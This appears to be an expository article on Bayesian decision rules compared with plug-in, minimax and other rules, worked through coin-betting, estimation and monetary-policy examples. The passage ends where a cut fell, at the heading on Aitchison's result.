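# Bayesian and robust decision rules under model uncertainty: when averaging over the posterior fails to beat simpler strategies

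## What does a Bayesian decision rule do, and what is it compared with?

Bayesian decision theory is a method for choosing an action when the outcome depends on quantities nobody knows exactly, such as the average return on a share or the bias of a coin. The decision maker writes down a probability model of the outcomes, assigns a probability distribution to these unknown quantities (the model's parameters), and updates that distribution as data come in. The Bayesian rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over the updated distribution.

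The theory has two roots. The first is statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald built in work that culminated in his 1950 treatise. As Manski (2019) explains in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, Wald proposed evaluating whole procedures, each of which assigns an action to every possible data set, and comparing them before seeing any data. The second root is the argument from coherence, which Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, trace to Leonard Savage and Morris DeGroot. According to this argument, a person who wants to decide coherently under uncertainty should encode prior knowledge as a probability distribution and update it by Bayes' formula.

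The Bayesian rule often only ties with cruder rules, and sometimes it loses to them, even though it uses the whole model and all the data. One would expect it to do better, at least when the model is right. How surprising these results are depends on what "the model is right" means and on how performance is measured.

### A decision with an unknown parameter

A decision problem starts with a set of actions $a$, a set of outcomes $y$, and a utility $u(a,y)$ for each pair. Loss is the negative of utility. The University of Bath's *Decision theory* lecture notes describe a way to assign utilities. The worst prospect gets a utility of 0 and the best gets 1. The utility of any prospect in between is the probability $p$ at which a person is indifferent between that prospect and a gamble that yields the best prospect with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise.

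Next comes the model. The likelihood $p(D\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the observed data $D$ if the parameter has the value $\theta$. The prior $\pi(\theta)$ is the distribution the decision maker gives to $\theta$ before the data, and Bayes' formula turns it into the posterior:

$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)}{\int p(D\mid\theta')\,\pi(\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

Averaging the model's forecasts over the posterior gives the posterior predictive, a single distribution for the next outcome:

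$$p(y\mid D)=\int p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

The Bayesian rule is to choose

$$a^*(D)=\arg\max_a \int u(a,y)\,p(y\mid D)\,dy$$

The guide to Stan, a programming language for statistical modelling, describes the same procedure in four steps: list the possible outcomes and decisions, specify a probability distribution of outcomes for each decision, define the utility, and choose the decision with the highest expected utility.

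One could also proceed the other way round, working out the expected utility of an action at each parameter value and then averaging those figures over the posterior. The answer is the same, as Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, points out. To see why, put the definition of the predictive into the expected utility and swap the order of integration, which is legitimate whenever the utility is bounded:

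$$\int u(a,y)\Big[\int p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta\Big]dy=\int\Big[\int u(a,y)\,p(y\mid\theta)\,dy\Big]p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

So someone who knows the posterior predictive can throw the posterior away and still make the same choice. (If the utility depends on $\theta$ itself, as when the task is to estimate it, one averages over the posterior directly. With a squared-error penalty the best estimate is the posterior mean.)

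For example, a coin lands heads with unknown probability $\theta$. A gambler sees three flips and may then buy, for 65 cents, a contract that pays 100 cents if the next flip lands heads. Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, frame their betting models this way because the price can be read directly as a probability. Buying gains $100\theta-65$ cents on average, which is positive exactly when $\theta$ exceeds 0.65.

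Suppose the gambler starts with a uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly over all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1, and sees two heads and a tail. The posterior density is then $12\theta^2(1-\theta)$, and the predictive probability of heads is its mean, 0.6. Buying has an expected utility of minus 5 cents and declining has an expected utility of zero, so the Bayesian gambler declines.

### The rival rules

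Someone using the plug-in rule estimates the parameters once and then acts as if the estimate were the truth. Manski calls this "as-if" optimisation and says it is widespread in econometrics. Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025) call it estimate-then-optimise in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, and use the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable. For the coin, that value is the observed frequency, two thirds. The plug-in gambler therefore expects a profit of about 1.7 cents from the contract and buys it.

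Simeone's complaint about the plug-in rule is that it discards the uncertainty about the parameters. Aldous and Bruss raise the same matter as an open question, whether people should make an allowance for the likely error in their own probabilities, and one of their models shows that it can pay. A bookmaker quotes a buying and a selling price on either side of an estimated probability. Gamblers' opinions spread evenly over a range of width $2L$, centred on the true probability. A bookmaker with no error should set each price $L/3$ away from the estimate. With an error of standard deviation $\sigma$, the best distance grows to

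$$\frac{L}{3}\Big(2-\sqrt{1-9\sigma^2/L^2}\Big)$$

which reaches twice the original distance at $\sigma=L/3$. A bookmaker who ignores the error quotes too narrow a gap. Averaging over a posterior is a systematic way of making such an allowance, though only as good as the prior and likelihood that go into it.

The sample-average rule uses no parametric model and picks the action that would have done best, on average, on the outcomes already observed. In the coin bet it matches the plug-in rule, because a single probability of heads describes any distribution over two outcomes. The two rules differ when the model restricts the distribution's shape, for instance when an analyst fits a bell curve to returns that have fat tails. Lan and colleagues also study a hybrid that keeps the model but picks the parameter value whose recommended action would have earned the most on the data.

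A fixed rule does not use the data. Examples are "never buy" and the investor's habit of splitting money equally among the available assets.

Robust rules are meant to give tolerable results across a set of models or priors. Maximin selects the action whose worst case is least bad. Minimax regret keeps the largest possible regret as small as possible, where regret is the shortfall from the best action available to someone who knew the truth. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) describes a family of rules that guard against the worst prior in a set. Such a rule is Bayesian if the set contains one prior and ordinary minimax if it contains every prior. In the coin bet, maximin applied to average gains means never buying, because any policy of sometimes buying loses money on average for some coin with $\theta$ below 0.65. Never buying forgoes the most, 35 cents, when the coin always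 lands heads.

### Four ways of keeping score

The Bayesian and plug-in gamblers both buy after three heads and both decline after one or none. They differ only after two heads, but that is enough to make their ranking depend on the criterion used.

**Posterior expected utility** is the average utility of an action under the posterior, given the observed data. After two heads, it is zero for declining and minus 5 cents for buying. No rule can score higher on this measure than the Bayesian rule, which is defined as maximising it, so a high score is weak evidence in the rule's favour for anyone who doubts the prior.

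**Risk at a fixed truth** holds $\theta$ at one value and averages over the data sets that might have arisen:

$$R(\theta,\delta)=\int L(\theta,\delta(D))\,p(D\mid\theta)\,dD$$

Here $\delta$ is the rule and $L(\theta,a)$ is the expected loss of action $a$ when the truth is $\theta$. Wald used "risk" to mean a procedure's average loss across samples, but the word's most common meaning, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes, is a decision with known probabilities. Measured in gains instead of losses, the Bayesian gambler averages $\theta^3(100\theta-65)$ cents. The plug-in gambler also buys after two heads, which adds $3\theta^2(1-\theta)(100\theta-65)$. This extra term is positive for coins above 0.65 and negative for coins below it, so neither rule dominates the other, meaning that neither does at least as well at every $\theta$ and better at some.

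**Bayes risk** averages the risk function over parameter values drawn from the prior:

$$r(\pi,\delta)=\int R(\theta,\delta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

The Bath notes reserve the term "Bayes risk" for the lowest value any decision can reach. Under the uniform prior, each count of heads from zero to three has probability one quarter. The Bayesian gambler gains an average of 15 cents after three heads, which makes 3.75 cents overall. The plug-in gambler loses 1.25 cents of this (a quarter of 5 cents) and ends with 2.5 cents. According to Lim, averaging the posterior expected loss, the first yardstick, over the data one expects to see gives the Bayes risk.

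*Price of information in games of chance* (2023) uses this kind of average to compare two ways of betting on a biased coin. Someone who puts the chance of heads at 75% might bet on heads three times in four, or every time. Averaged over many draws of the bias, always betting on the likelier side does better. If the 75% is accurate, always betting on heads wins 75% of bets, while betting on heads three times in four wins 62.5%.

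**Realised utility** is what the chosen action actually yields, in one run or summed over a series. If the flip after two heads is another head, the plug-in gambler gains 35 cents and the Bayesian gains nothing. The Bayesian gives this outcome a probability of 60%. At that probability, the plug-in gambler usually comes out ahead but loses money on average, because each loss is 65 cents.

| Measure (cents) | Bayesian rule | Plug-in rule |
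|---|---|---|
| Posterior expected utility after two heads | 0 | −5 |
| Mean gain when $\theta=0.8$ | 7.7 | 13.4 |
| Mean gain when $\theta=0.5$ | −1.9 | −7.5 |
| Mean gain over the uniform prior | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| Realised: two heads, then heads | 0 | 35 |
| Realised: two heads, then tails | 0 | −65 |

Luck averages out over a long series of bets, but the average winnings depend on how the series is generated. If a thousand people each watch three flips of the same 0.8 coin and then bet once, they win about 134 dollars in total with the plug-in rule and about 77 with the Bayesian rule. If each person instead gets a new coin, with $\theta$ drawn from the uniform prior, the expected totals are 25 dollars with the plug-in rule and 37.50 with the Bayesian rule. The difference between these totals has a standard deviation of nearly 8 dollars, so the Bayesian total still falls behind in about one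 series in twenty. With only a few dozen rounds, the difference an experimenter measures is mostly noise.

Reinvesting winnings complicates things further, because gains then multiply. John Kelly showed in 1956 that, for an even-money bet on a coin with a known probability $p$ of heads above one half, staking a fraction $2p-1$ of one's wealth each time beats any other fixed fraction in the long run. *Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning* (2016) starts from this result. Staking everything each time gives a higher expected final wealth but almost certain ruin. When $p$ is unknown, one version of Kelly's strategy uses an estimate slightly closer to one half than the observed frequency. After two heads in three tosses, this estimate is 0.625, while the uniform prior gives 0.6.

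### Two meanings of "correctly specified"

Statisticians usually call a model correctly specified when one of its parameter values generates the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, defines the term this way. Lan and colleagues call the same condition "well-specified" and add that it rarely holds in practice. The definition concerns only the likelihood, so a model can meet it with any prior, even a poor one.

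The stricter sense requires a correct prior as well. For Liu and colleagues, this means that the analyst's prior must match the distribution that generates the true parameters. Simeone likewise says that the Bayesian gambler's forecast of gains is reliable only if both the family of distributions and the prior are valid.

In the coin example, suppose a mint makes equal numbers of coins with $\theta=0.6$ and $\theta=0.8$. The likelihood is exactly right, but the uniform prior is not. The Bayesian gambler who uses that prior gains 3.3 cents a bet on average, while the plug-in gambler gains 5.1. A gambler who knew the mint's proportions and used them as the prior would put the chance of heads after two heads at 0.69, buy the contract, and average 5.1 cents a bet. The correct prior does no better than the plug-in rule because the plug-in gambler was already making the best available choices.

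Much of the apparent paradox comes from confusing these two senses. An experimenter who simulates data at one fixed parameter value and gives the Bayesian rule a flat prior, meant to express ignorance, has met the first condition but not the second. If a simpler rule does better in that simulation, the result contradicts no theorem, because the Bayesian rule's guarantee covers only its average performance over the prior it uses.

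Jewson notes that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate in models with a finite number of parameters, but that more data generally cannot correct a wrong likelihood. After 200 heads in 300 flips, for example, the uniform prior gives a predictive probability of 0.666, close to the observed frequency of 0.667, and both gamblers buy. The prior still matters when there is little data, and Liu and colleagues observe that an analyst can test the likelihood against the data but seldom has a reliable way to test the prior.

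Often the true parameter was not drawn from any population. The long-run return of a particular stock market, for example, is a single fixed number. Liu and colleagues take the strict view that if the true parameter is a fixed point, any prior that spreads its probability over more than that point is misspecified. The only correct prior would then put all its probability on the true value, and someone who already knew that value would not need data. Jewson instead requires the prior to record exactly what the user believed beforehand, and adds that people almost never meet this requirement in practice. If a prior did meet it, the Bayesian rule would be the best choice according to the user's own beliefs, however well or badly it performed at the true parameter value.

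## What is the Bayesian rule guaranteed to win?

If the true parameter values come from the prior that the Bayesian rule uses, no rule has a lower Bayes risk. This is the rule's main guarantee, and it is about average performance. Wald's complete class theorem is about performance at each true parameter value, and a theorem I. J. Good published in 1967 is about the value of looking at evidence before acting. Each of these results holds from a particular point of view, and none guarantees that the Bayesian rule will beat a simpler one in a given case.

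### The lowest average loss

The proof of the main guarantee takes a few lines. Write out the Bayes risk in full and swap the order of integration:

$$r(\pi,\delta)=\int\!\!\int L(\theta,\delta(D))\,p(D\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,dD\,d\theta=\int\Big[\int L(\theta,\delta(D))\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta\Big]\,m(D)\,dD$$

Here $m(D)=\int p(D\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$ is the probability of the data set $D$, averaged over the prior, and the second equality uses Bayes' formula, $p(D\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)=p(\theta\mid D)\,m(D)$. The bracket is the posterior expected loss of the action taken after $D$. The Bayesian rule minimizes the bracket for each data set separately. Since $m(D)$ is never negative, no other rule can make the whole integral smaller. Goldstein's lecture notes, *Statistical Decision Theory*, give the proof in this form.

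The same lines show the size of the Bayesian rule's advantage. It comes only from data sets where a rival picks a worse action, each weighted by its probability, as the plug-in gambler's purchase after two heads was in the coin bet.

The proof relies on five assumptions:

- The prior is proper, meaning that it integrates to one. Under a flat prior over the whole number line, $m(D)$ is not a probability distribution, and the Bayes risk is often infinite for every rule, which leaves nothing to minimise.
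- The true parameter values come from that prior. If they come from some other distribution, the lowest average loss belongs to the Bayesian rule for that other distribution.
- The likelihood is right. The term $p(D\mid\theta)$ describes how the data arise and also enters Bayes' formula. If the data arise in some other way, the bracket no longer gives the average loss on the data set $D$.
- The computation is exact. Small errors do limited harm, though: if the posterior expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum on every data set, the Bayes risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum too.
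- The score is the same utility that the rule maximised.

Two kinds of people can rely on the result: those who know how the true values arise, like the owner of the mint, and those whose prior matches exactly what they believe. The second group can expect the smallest loss according to their own beliefs. Jewson thought such exact priors were rare. Grünwald (2023) agrees in *The E-Posterior*, saying that people nearly always use "pragmatic" priors instead because they lack time, computing power or imagination.

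### Ten tosses of a coin

Suppose someone tosses a coin 10 times, sees $x$ heads, and has to estimate the probability of heads $\theta$. The loss is the squared error. The raw frequency is $x/10$. The Bayesian estimate under a uniform prior is the posterior mean, $(x+1)/12$. Both belong to a family of estimates of the form $(x+c)/(10+2c)$, which amounts to adding $c$ imaginary heads and $c$ imaginary tails to the record. The risk function of any member is its variance plus its squared bias:

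$$R(\theta)=\frac{c^2+(10-4c^2)\,\theta(1-\theta)}{(10+2c)^2}$$

This formula also gives the minimax estimate, the one with the smallest worst-case risk. If $4c^2=10$ ($c$ is about 1.58), the term containing $\theta$ vanishes and the risk is 0.0144 for every coin. The resulting estimate, $(x+1.58)/13.16$, is also a Bayesian estimate, for a dome-shaped prior centred on one half.

A Bayesian rule with constant risk is always minimax, and *A simple minimax estimator for quantum states* (2012) contains a short proof. Any other rule's worst-case risk is at least as large as its average risk under the prior, which is at least as large as the Bayesian rule's average risk. Because the Bayesian rule's risk is constant, its average equals its worst case. *On the Bayesness, minimaxity, and admissibility of point estimators of allelic frequencies* (2015) uses the same approach for gene frequencies, adjusting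 the prior until the risk is constant. Statisticians call the resulting prior "least favourable" because the Bayesian rule for it has a higher average loss than the Bayesian rule for any other prior.

| Risk (squared error) | Raw frequency | Uniform-prior mean | Minimax estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the uniform prior | 0.0167 | 0.0139 | 0.0144 |
| Worst case | 0.0250 | 0.0174 | 0.0144 |
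| At $\theta=0.5$ | 0.0250 | 0.0174 | 0.0144 |
| At $\theta=0.2$ | 0.0160 | 0.0136 | 0.0144 |
| At $\theta=0.05$ | 0.0048 | 0.0089 | 0.0144 |

The uniform-prior mean has the lowest average, as it must. Its average of 0.0139 can also be calculated from the posterior variance. The University of Bath notes show that, under squared error, the posterior expected loss of the posterior mean is the posterior variance, so the Bayes risk is the posterior variance averaged over the possible data, weighted by their probability under the prior. Under the uniform prior, all eleven possible counts of heads are equally likely. The posterior variance ranges from 0.0059 after no heads (or ten) to 0.0192 after five, and the average is 0.0139.

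The uniform-prior mean has the lowest average risk of the three under its own prior, but it has the lowest risk for only about 19% of the coins drawn from that prior. These coins lie in two narrow bands, with $\theta$ between 0.138 and 0.235 or between 0.765 and 0.862. The raw frequency has the lowest risk when $\theta$ is outside the range 0.138 to 0.862, and the minimax estimate has the lowest when $\theta$ is between 0.235 and 0.765. The uniform-prior mean does best on average because its risk is never very far above the lowest of the three, whereas the raw frequency does badly on fair coins and the minimax estimate does badly on lopsided ones.

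In *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method*, Nguyen, Pal and Dang (2026) reach a similar conclusion about Beta priors, which include the uniform and the dome-shaped prior. Some of the resulting posterior means have a lower worst-case risk than the raw frequency, but not a lower risk at every $\theta$.

The ranking also depends on the loss. Suppose errors matter more for very lopsided coins, so the score is the squared error divided by $\theta(1-\theta)$. Goldstein's notes give the best estimate under a weighted squared error as a weighted posterior mean. With the same uniform prior and data, that estimate is $x/10$, the raw frequency. The ordinary posterior mean has infinite average loss on this score because it never falls below one twelfth, however close $\theta$ is to zero.

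### Admissibility and the complete class theorem

A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. Goldstein gives the sample median as an example of an inadmissible rule for estimating the centre of a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a known spread. The median's risk is roughly 1.57 times that of the sample mean wherever the true centre lies, so there is no reason to use it under this model and loss.

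Admissibility is a weak requirement. A rule that always estimates a coin's $\theta$ as 0.5, without looking at the tosses, is admissible because it has zero loss when the coin is fair, and any other rule with zero loss there would also have to estimate 0.5 on every data set.

Bayesian rules are admissible under fairly mild conditions. A rule that dominated the Bayesian rule would have lower risk at some $\theta$ and no higher risk anywhere else. If the prior gives weight to every region of parameter values and the risk functions are continuous, the improvement extends to a region with positive prior probability. The dominating rule would then have a lower Bayes risk, which the earlier proof rules out as long as the Bayes risk is finite. Both the uniform-prior mean and the minimax estimate meet these conditions, so no rule dominates either of them. Admissibility can fail when the prior is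 improper. With three or more unknown normal means, for example, another estimator dominates the flat-prior estimate.

Conversely, Wald's complete class theorem states that, under suitable conditions, the Bayesian rules form a complete class, meaning that every rule outside the class is dominated by some rule inside it. Every admissible rule is then Bayesian for some prior.

We can see why by plotting the case where $\theta$ has just two possible values. Each rule is a point, with its risk at the first value on the horizontal axis and its risk at the second on the vertical. Choosing between two rules at random gives the points on the line segment between them, so the set of achievable points is convex. An admissible rule lies on the lower-left edge of this set, and some straight line touches the set at that point with the rest of the set on or above it. The slope of this line determines two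 nonnegative weights that sum to one. These weights are a prior, and the rule has the lowest average risk under it.

How much of this survives in larger problems depends on the range of $\theta$. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, set out the conditions:

- If $\theta$ has finitely many possible values and losses are finite, every admissible rule is Bayesian, and every Bayesian rule whose prior gives weight to all the values is admissible. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, treated the case in which the number of possible decisions is finite as well.
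- If the parameters and actions each fill a closed and bounded set, the Bayesian rules still form a complete class, provided that the likelihood, the loss and all the risk functions are continuous. The coin problem, with $\theta$ anywhere from 0 to 1, meets these conditions.
- If the range is unbounded, an admissible rule need not be Bayesian. The mean of a normal sample is admissible when the centre could be any real number, but no proper prior makes it the Bayesian rule. It is the limit of Bayesian rules whose priors grow ever wider, and it is also what Bayes' formula gives for an improper flat prior.

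Duanmu and Roy recover a version of the theorem for unbounded problems by allowing priors with infinitely small probabilities. A rule's Bayes risk is within an infinitely small amount of the best under some such prior exactly when no rival beats it by a fixed margin at every $\theta$.

The coin example shows how little a rule may need to do to count as "Bayesian" in this theorem. The raw frequency is admissible, so some proper prior must make it Bayesian. One such prior puts half its probability on a two-headed coin and half on a two-tailed coin. Under that prior, the raw frequency is always exactly right. But the prior gives no probability to seeing both heads and tails, so any answer after such a result counts as Bayesian. Someone could report the share of tails instead of the share of heads whenever both faces turn up, and that rule would also be Bayesian for this prior, although the raw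 frequency dominates it. This is why the earlier argument required the prior to give weight to every region.

Admissibility, unlike the guarantee about averages, does not depend on where the true values come from. It compares risk functions, so it holds for anyone who accepts the likelihood and the loss. But it only rules out a rival that is at least as good everywhere, and in the coin problem each of the three estimates does best at some values of $\theta$. The theorem also does not help us choose a prior, which limits its use as a defence of Bayesianism.

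### Good's theorem on free evidence

Good's theorem answers a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked in 1957 why probabilities based on more evidence are better guides to action than probabilities based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof step by step. An agent can choose an action now, or first make a free observation with possible results $e_1,\dots,e_t$ and then choose. Write $EU(a\mid e_k)$ for the expected utility of action $a$ after the result $e_k$. The two options are worth

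$$\max_a\sum_k P(e_k)\,EU(a\mid e_k)\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a EU(a\mid e_k)$$

and the second is never smaller than the first. Choosing now means settling on one action for all the results, while an agent who waits can vary the action or keep to the same one. The two are equal only if a single action is best after every result that might occur. The theorem also follows from the proof about Bayes risk, because ignoring the data is itself a decision rule and therefore cannot have a lower Bayes risk than the Bayesian rule.

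With a uniform prior and no tosses observed, the gambler declines the 65-cent contract on the coin, so the expected gain is zero. Observing one free toss before deciding raises the expected gain to 0.83 cents, two raise it to 3.33, three to 3.75, and four to 4 cents. Learning $\theta$ exactly would raise it to 6.1 cents.

All these figures are averages over the gambler's own prior. If the coin is fair, a gambler who declines without looking loses nothing, while one who looks at three tosses and then follows the Bayesian rule loses 1.9 cents on average, because three heads sometimes turn up and make the contract look attractive. Ahmed and Salow make the same point in *Don't Look Now* about a racing tip, which might mislead and is better to hear only in expectation, given the agent's prior beliefs.

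The logician Janina Hosiasson made a related argument in 1931, and one version concerns money actually won. She assumed that the gambler's probabilities equal the real frequencies. Torsell illustrates this with a bag in which 40% of the coins are red and land heads with probability 0.8, while the rest are blue and land heads with probability 0.3, so the average coin is fair. A gambler who cannot see the colours would decline the 65-cent contract every time. One who can see them would buy it only for red coins and make 15 cents on each on average, or 6 cents per coin in the bag. The gambler actually wins this extra money only because the probabilities are right. In a second argument, Hosiasson dropped most of the assumption about frequencies and compared expected gains, as Good later did.

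The theorem has exceptions, though they are unusual from a statistician's point of view. Good assumed that looking at the evidence does not itself reduce the payoff or change what the actions are worth. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel but can first find out, free of charge, who the villain is. Knowing would spoil the book, so it is better not to look.

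Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case, in which a person glances at a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. The person can place the hand only to within one position either way. Suppose the hand is at 53. The glance narrows the position to 52, 53 or 54, two of which are even, so the person now gives probability two thirds to an even number. The person therefore accepts a bet that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the number is even, and loses. When the hand is at an even number, the person loses the same bet on odd. Because the glance leads to a losing bet wherever the hand is, someone who understood this in advance would refuse to look.

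The case depends on the claim that a person can receive evidence without knowing exactly what it is, which some philosophers dispute. The case does not arise when the evidence is a recorded count of heads, because the possible counts exclude one another and anyone who reads the record knows which one occurred.

### Single data sets and other supplies of coins

On a single data set, any of the three estimates of $\theta$ may be the closest. If a coin with $\theta=0.3$ lands heads three times in ten, the raw frequency is exactly right and the uniform-prior mean is 0.333. The Bayesian estimate still has the lowest posterior expected loss, as it does on every data set, but that loss is averaged over the posterior rather than calculated at the true $\theta$. As in the coin bet, the estimate that is closer more often can also have the higher average loss. For a coin with $\theta=0.05$, ten tosses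 produce no heads about 60% of the time, and the uniform-prior mean of 0.083 is then closer to the truth than the raw frequency of zero. But the uniform-prior mean has nearly twice the average loss, because it is much too high when a head or two appears.

A different supply of coins can also change how the estimates rank by average risk. The risk depends on $\theta$ only through $\theta(1-\theta)$, so only the average of that quantity over the supply matters. Under the uniform prior, this average is 0.167. The uniform-prior mean has a higher average risk than the raw frequency if it is below 0.119, and a higher average risk than the minimax estimate if it is above 0.180. For example, suppose the unknown is the defect rate of a factory's products, and rates across factories are spread evenly between zero and 20%. The raw frequency then has an average risk of 0.0087, compared with 0.0106 for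 the uniform-prior mean.

Empirical Bayes fits the prior's settings to the data before applying Bayes' formula. It can work when there are many coins from the same supply, but Nguyen and colleagues prove that the usual method fails with only one coin. When the tosses include both heads and tails, the fit keeps improving as the Beta prior narrows around the observed frequency, so no Beta prior fits best. In the limit, the estimate is again the raw frequency.

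A convenient prior can also give a wrong forecast of the loss. Before the tosses, someone who uses the uniform prior expects an average squared error of 0.0139. If every coin is fair, the actual average is 0.0174, a quarter more. Grünwald warns of this kind of overconfidence when the likelihood is correct and only the prior is wrong.

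## When does averaging over the posterior hardly change the result?

The Bayesian rule uses the whole posterior, but in many problems it leads to the same action as a plug-in rule, or to one so similar that the expected loss is almost the same.

The coin bet in the first section is an example. The contract's expected gain is $100\theta-65$ cents, which is linear in $\theta$, so averaging it over the posterior gives the same answer as inserting the posterior mean. The two gamblers disagreed after two heads only because the plug-in gambler inserted the observed frequency, 0.667, instead of the posterior mean, 0.6. A plug-in gambler who used 0.6 would have declined the contract too.

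### Certainty equivalence

Suppose a central bank wants to bring some outcome $y$ to a target $t$. Its action $a$ moves the outcome one for one, and an outside influence $w$ is added, so $y=a+w$. The loss is the squared miss. If $w$ has mean $m$ and variance $v$ under the posterior predictive, the expected loss is

$$E\big[(a+w-t)^2\big]=(a+m-t)^2+v$$

The best action is $a=t-m$. The variance makes the bank worse off but does not change its best action, whether the variance comes from random shocks or from uncertainty about their average. A plug-in rule that uses the posterior mean is therefore the Bayesian rule.

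Herbert Simon called this property certainty equivalence in 1956 and established it for decisions over several periods. *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (Theil, 1957) also established it for such decisions. Under the standard conditions, a quadratic loss and linear equations for how the situation evolves, the best first-period action is the one a planner would choose if every uncertain quantity were sure to equal its mean.

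QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* checks the result numerically. Each period, 90% of a deviation from target carries over, the policymaker adds a correction, and a random shock arrives. Deviations and corrections both incur quadratic losses. The best policy corrects about 52% of the current deviation, whether the shocks have a standard deviation of 0 or 3. The expected total loss does rise with the variance of the shocks, which add about 28 units at a standard deviation of 1 and about 252 at 3.

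This made it harder for economists to explain why central banks change interest rates in small steps. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000) recounts that most policy models had a quadratic objective, a linear economy with a known structure, and additive shocks. In such a model, uncertainty about future shocks gives no reason for caution.

### Brainard's uncertain multiplier

In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), William Brainard found that when the effect of the policy itself is uncertain, the best policy differs significantly from the best policy under certainty.

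Let the target be 1 and the outcome be $y=ba$, where the multiplier $b$ has a posterior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $s$. The expected loss is now

$$E\big[(ba-1)^2\big]=(a-1)^2+s^2a^2$$

A larger action now makes the outcome more uncertain. The plug-in rule sets $a=1$ and has an expected loss of $s^2$. The Bayesian rule sets $a=1/(1+s^2)$, which lowers the expected loss to $s^2/(1+s^2)$.

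If $s=0.2$, the Bayesian action is 0.96 and the expected loss falls from 0.040 to 0.038, about 4%. If $s=0.5$, the action is 0.8 and the loss falls from 0.25 to 0.20, a 20% saving. Additive noise would leave both actions unchanged and raise both losses by the same amount, so the percentage saving would be smaller. For example, noise of variance 0.25 would reduce the 20% saving to 10%.

These reductions in loss are averages over the posterior. Suppose the multiplier is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, which gives $s=0.5$. The plug-in action has a loss of 0.25 in either case. The Bayesian action has a loss of 0.04 if the multiplier is 1.5 but 0.36 if it is 0.5. It would also do worse than the plug-in action if the multiplier were 1, because the plug-in action would then hit the target.

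Drawing on Brainard's result, Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, advised central bankers to work out the right policy while ignoring uncertainty, "and then do less", as reported in *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999). But the Bayesian rule can also call for doing more. If an additive shock has mean zero and covariance $c$ with the multiplier, the best action becomes $(1-c)/(1+s^2)$, which is greater than 1 when $c$ is below $-s^2$. Jefferson (2024), in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, notes that when policymakers are unsure how persistent inflation is, a Bayesian analysis tends to favour a stronger response than certainty equivalence does.

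### Why a slightly wrong action costs so little

At $s=0.2$, the plug-in action is about 4% too large, yet the extra loss is only 0.0015. The reason is that expected loss is flat at its minimum. Write $\ell(a)$ for the posterior expected loss and $a^*$ for the Bayesian action. If the loss is smooth and $a$ can vary continuously, the slope at $a^*$ is zero, so

$$\ell(a)-\ell(a^*)\approx\tfrac12\,\ell''(a^*)\,(a-a^*)^2$$

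Halving the error in the action quarters the extra loss. In Brainard's problem, this loss is exactly $(1+s^2)(a-a^*)^2$. Lowering $s$ from 0.5 to 0.2 shrinks the gap between the actions by a factor of about five and the loss avoided by averaging by a factor of more than thirty.

More data usually narrow the posterior, with its variance falling roughly in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ observations. In Brainard's problem, the gap between the actions then also falls like $1/n$, and the saving from averaging falls like $1/n^2$. Four times as much data would halve $s$ from 0.5 to 0.25 and cut the saving from 0.05 to less than 0.004, or from 20% of the plug-in loss to 6%. The loss from not knowing the multiplier falls only like $1/n$, and averaging cannot remove it.

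### Predictive and plug-in distributions converge

The same thing happens to whole forecasts. Suppose we have $n$ draws from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a known variance of 1. The plug-in forecast for the next draw is a normal distribution centred on the sample mean, with variance 1. With a flat prior, the posterior predictive has the same centre and a variance of $1+1/n$.

At $n=100$, the probabilities that the two forecasts give to any event differ by at most about 0.0024. If utility is bounded, acting on the plug-in forecast therefore lowers expected utility under the posterior predictive by at most half a percent of the gap between the best and worst utilities. Both forecasts are much further from the truth, because both are centred on a sample mean that differs slightly from the true mean. For each forecast, the largest error in any event's probability is about 0.03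 on average.

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that this convergence is general. Even when the model is misspecified, convergence occurs with high probability if the model's forecasts vary smoothly with the parameter and both the posterior and the estimate settle on the same parameter value. Their proof also covers power posteriors, which raise the likelihood to a power before applying Bayes' formula. In a simulation with 1,000 data sets, a wide range of powers gave almost equally accurate forecasts.

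They warn, however, that the plug-in forecast is "unsafe" in small samples. A coin with $\theta=0.6$ lands tails five times in a row about 1% of the time. The plug-in forecast then gives heads a probability of zero, while the uniform prior gives one seventh. Even with 100 observations, the choice of power affected forecast accuracy in some of their coin simulations.

A large data set can also contain little information about the quantity that matters. *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2026) compares two census tracts, A and B, using data on 10,056 tracts. A method that estimates how the tracts vary and treats the estimate as exact gives odds of 128 to 1 that B ranks above A. Averaging over the uncertainty in that estimate lowers the odds to 12 to 1. Someone who only has to pick the higher tract chooses B either way, but a bet on A that pays 50 to 1 looks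 good at odds of 12 to 1 and bad at 128 to 1.

### Aitchison's result

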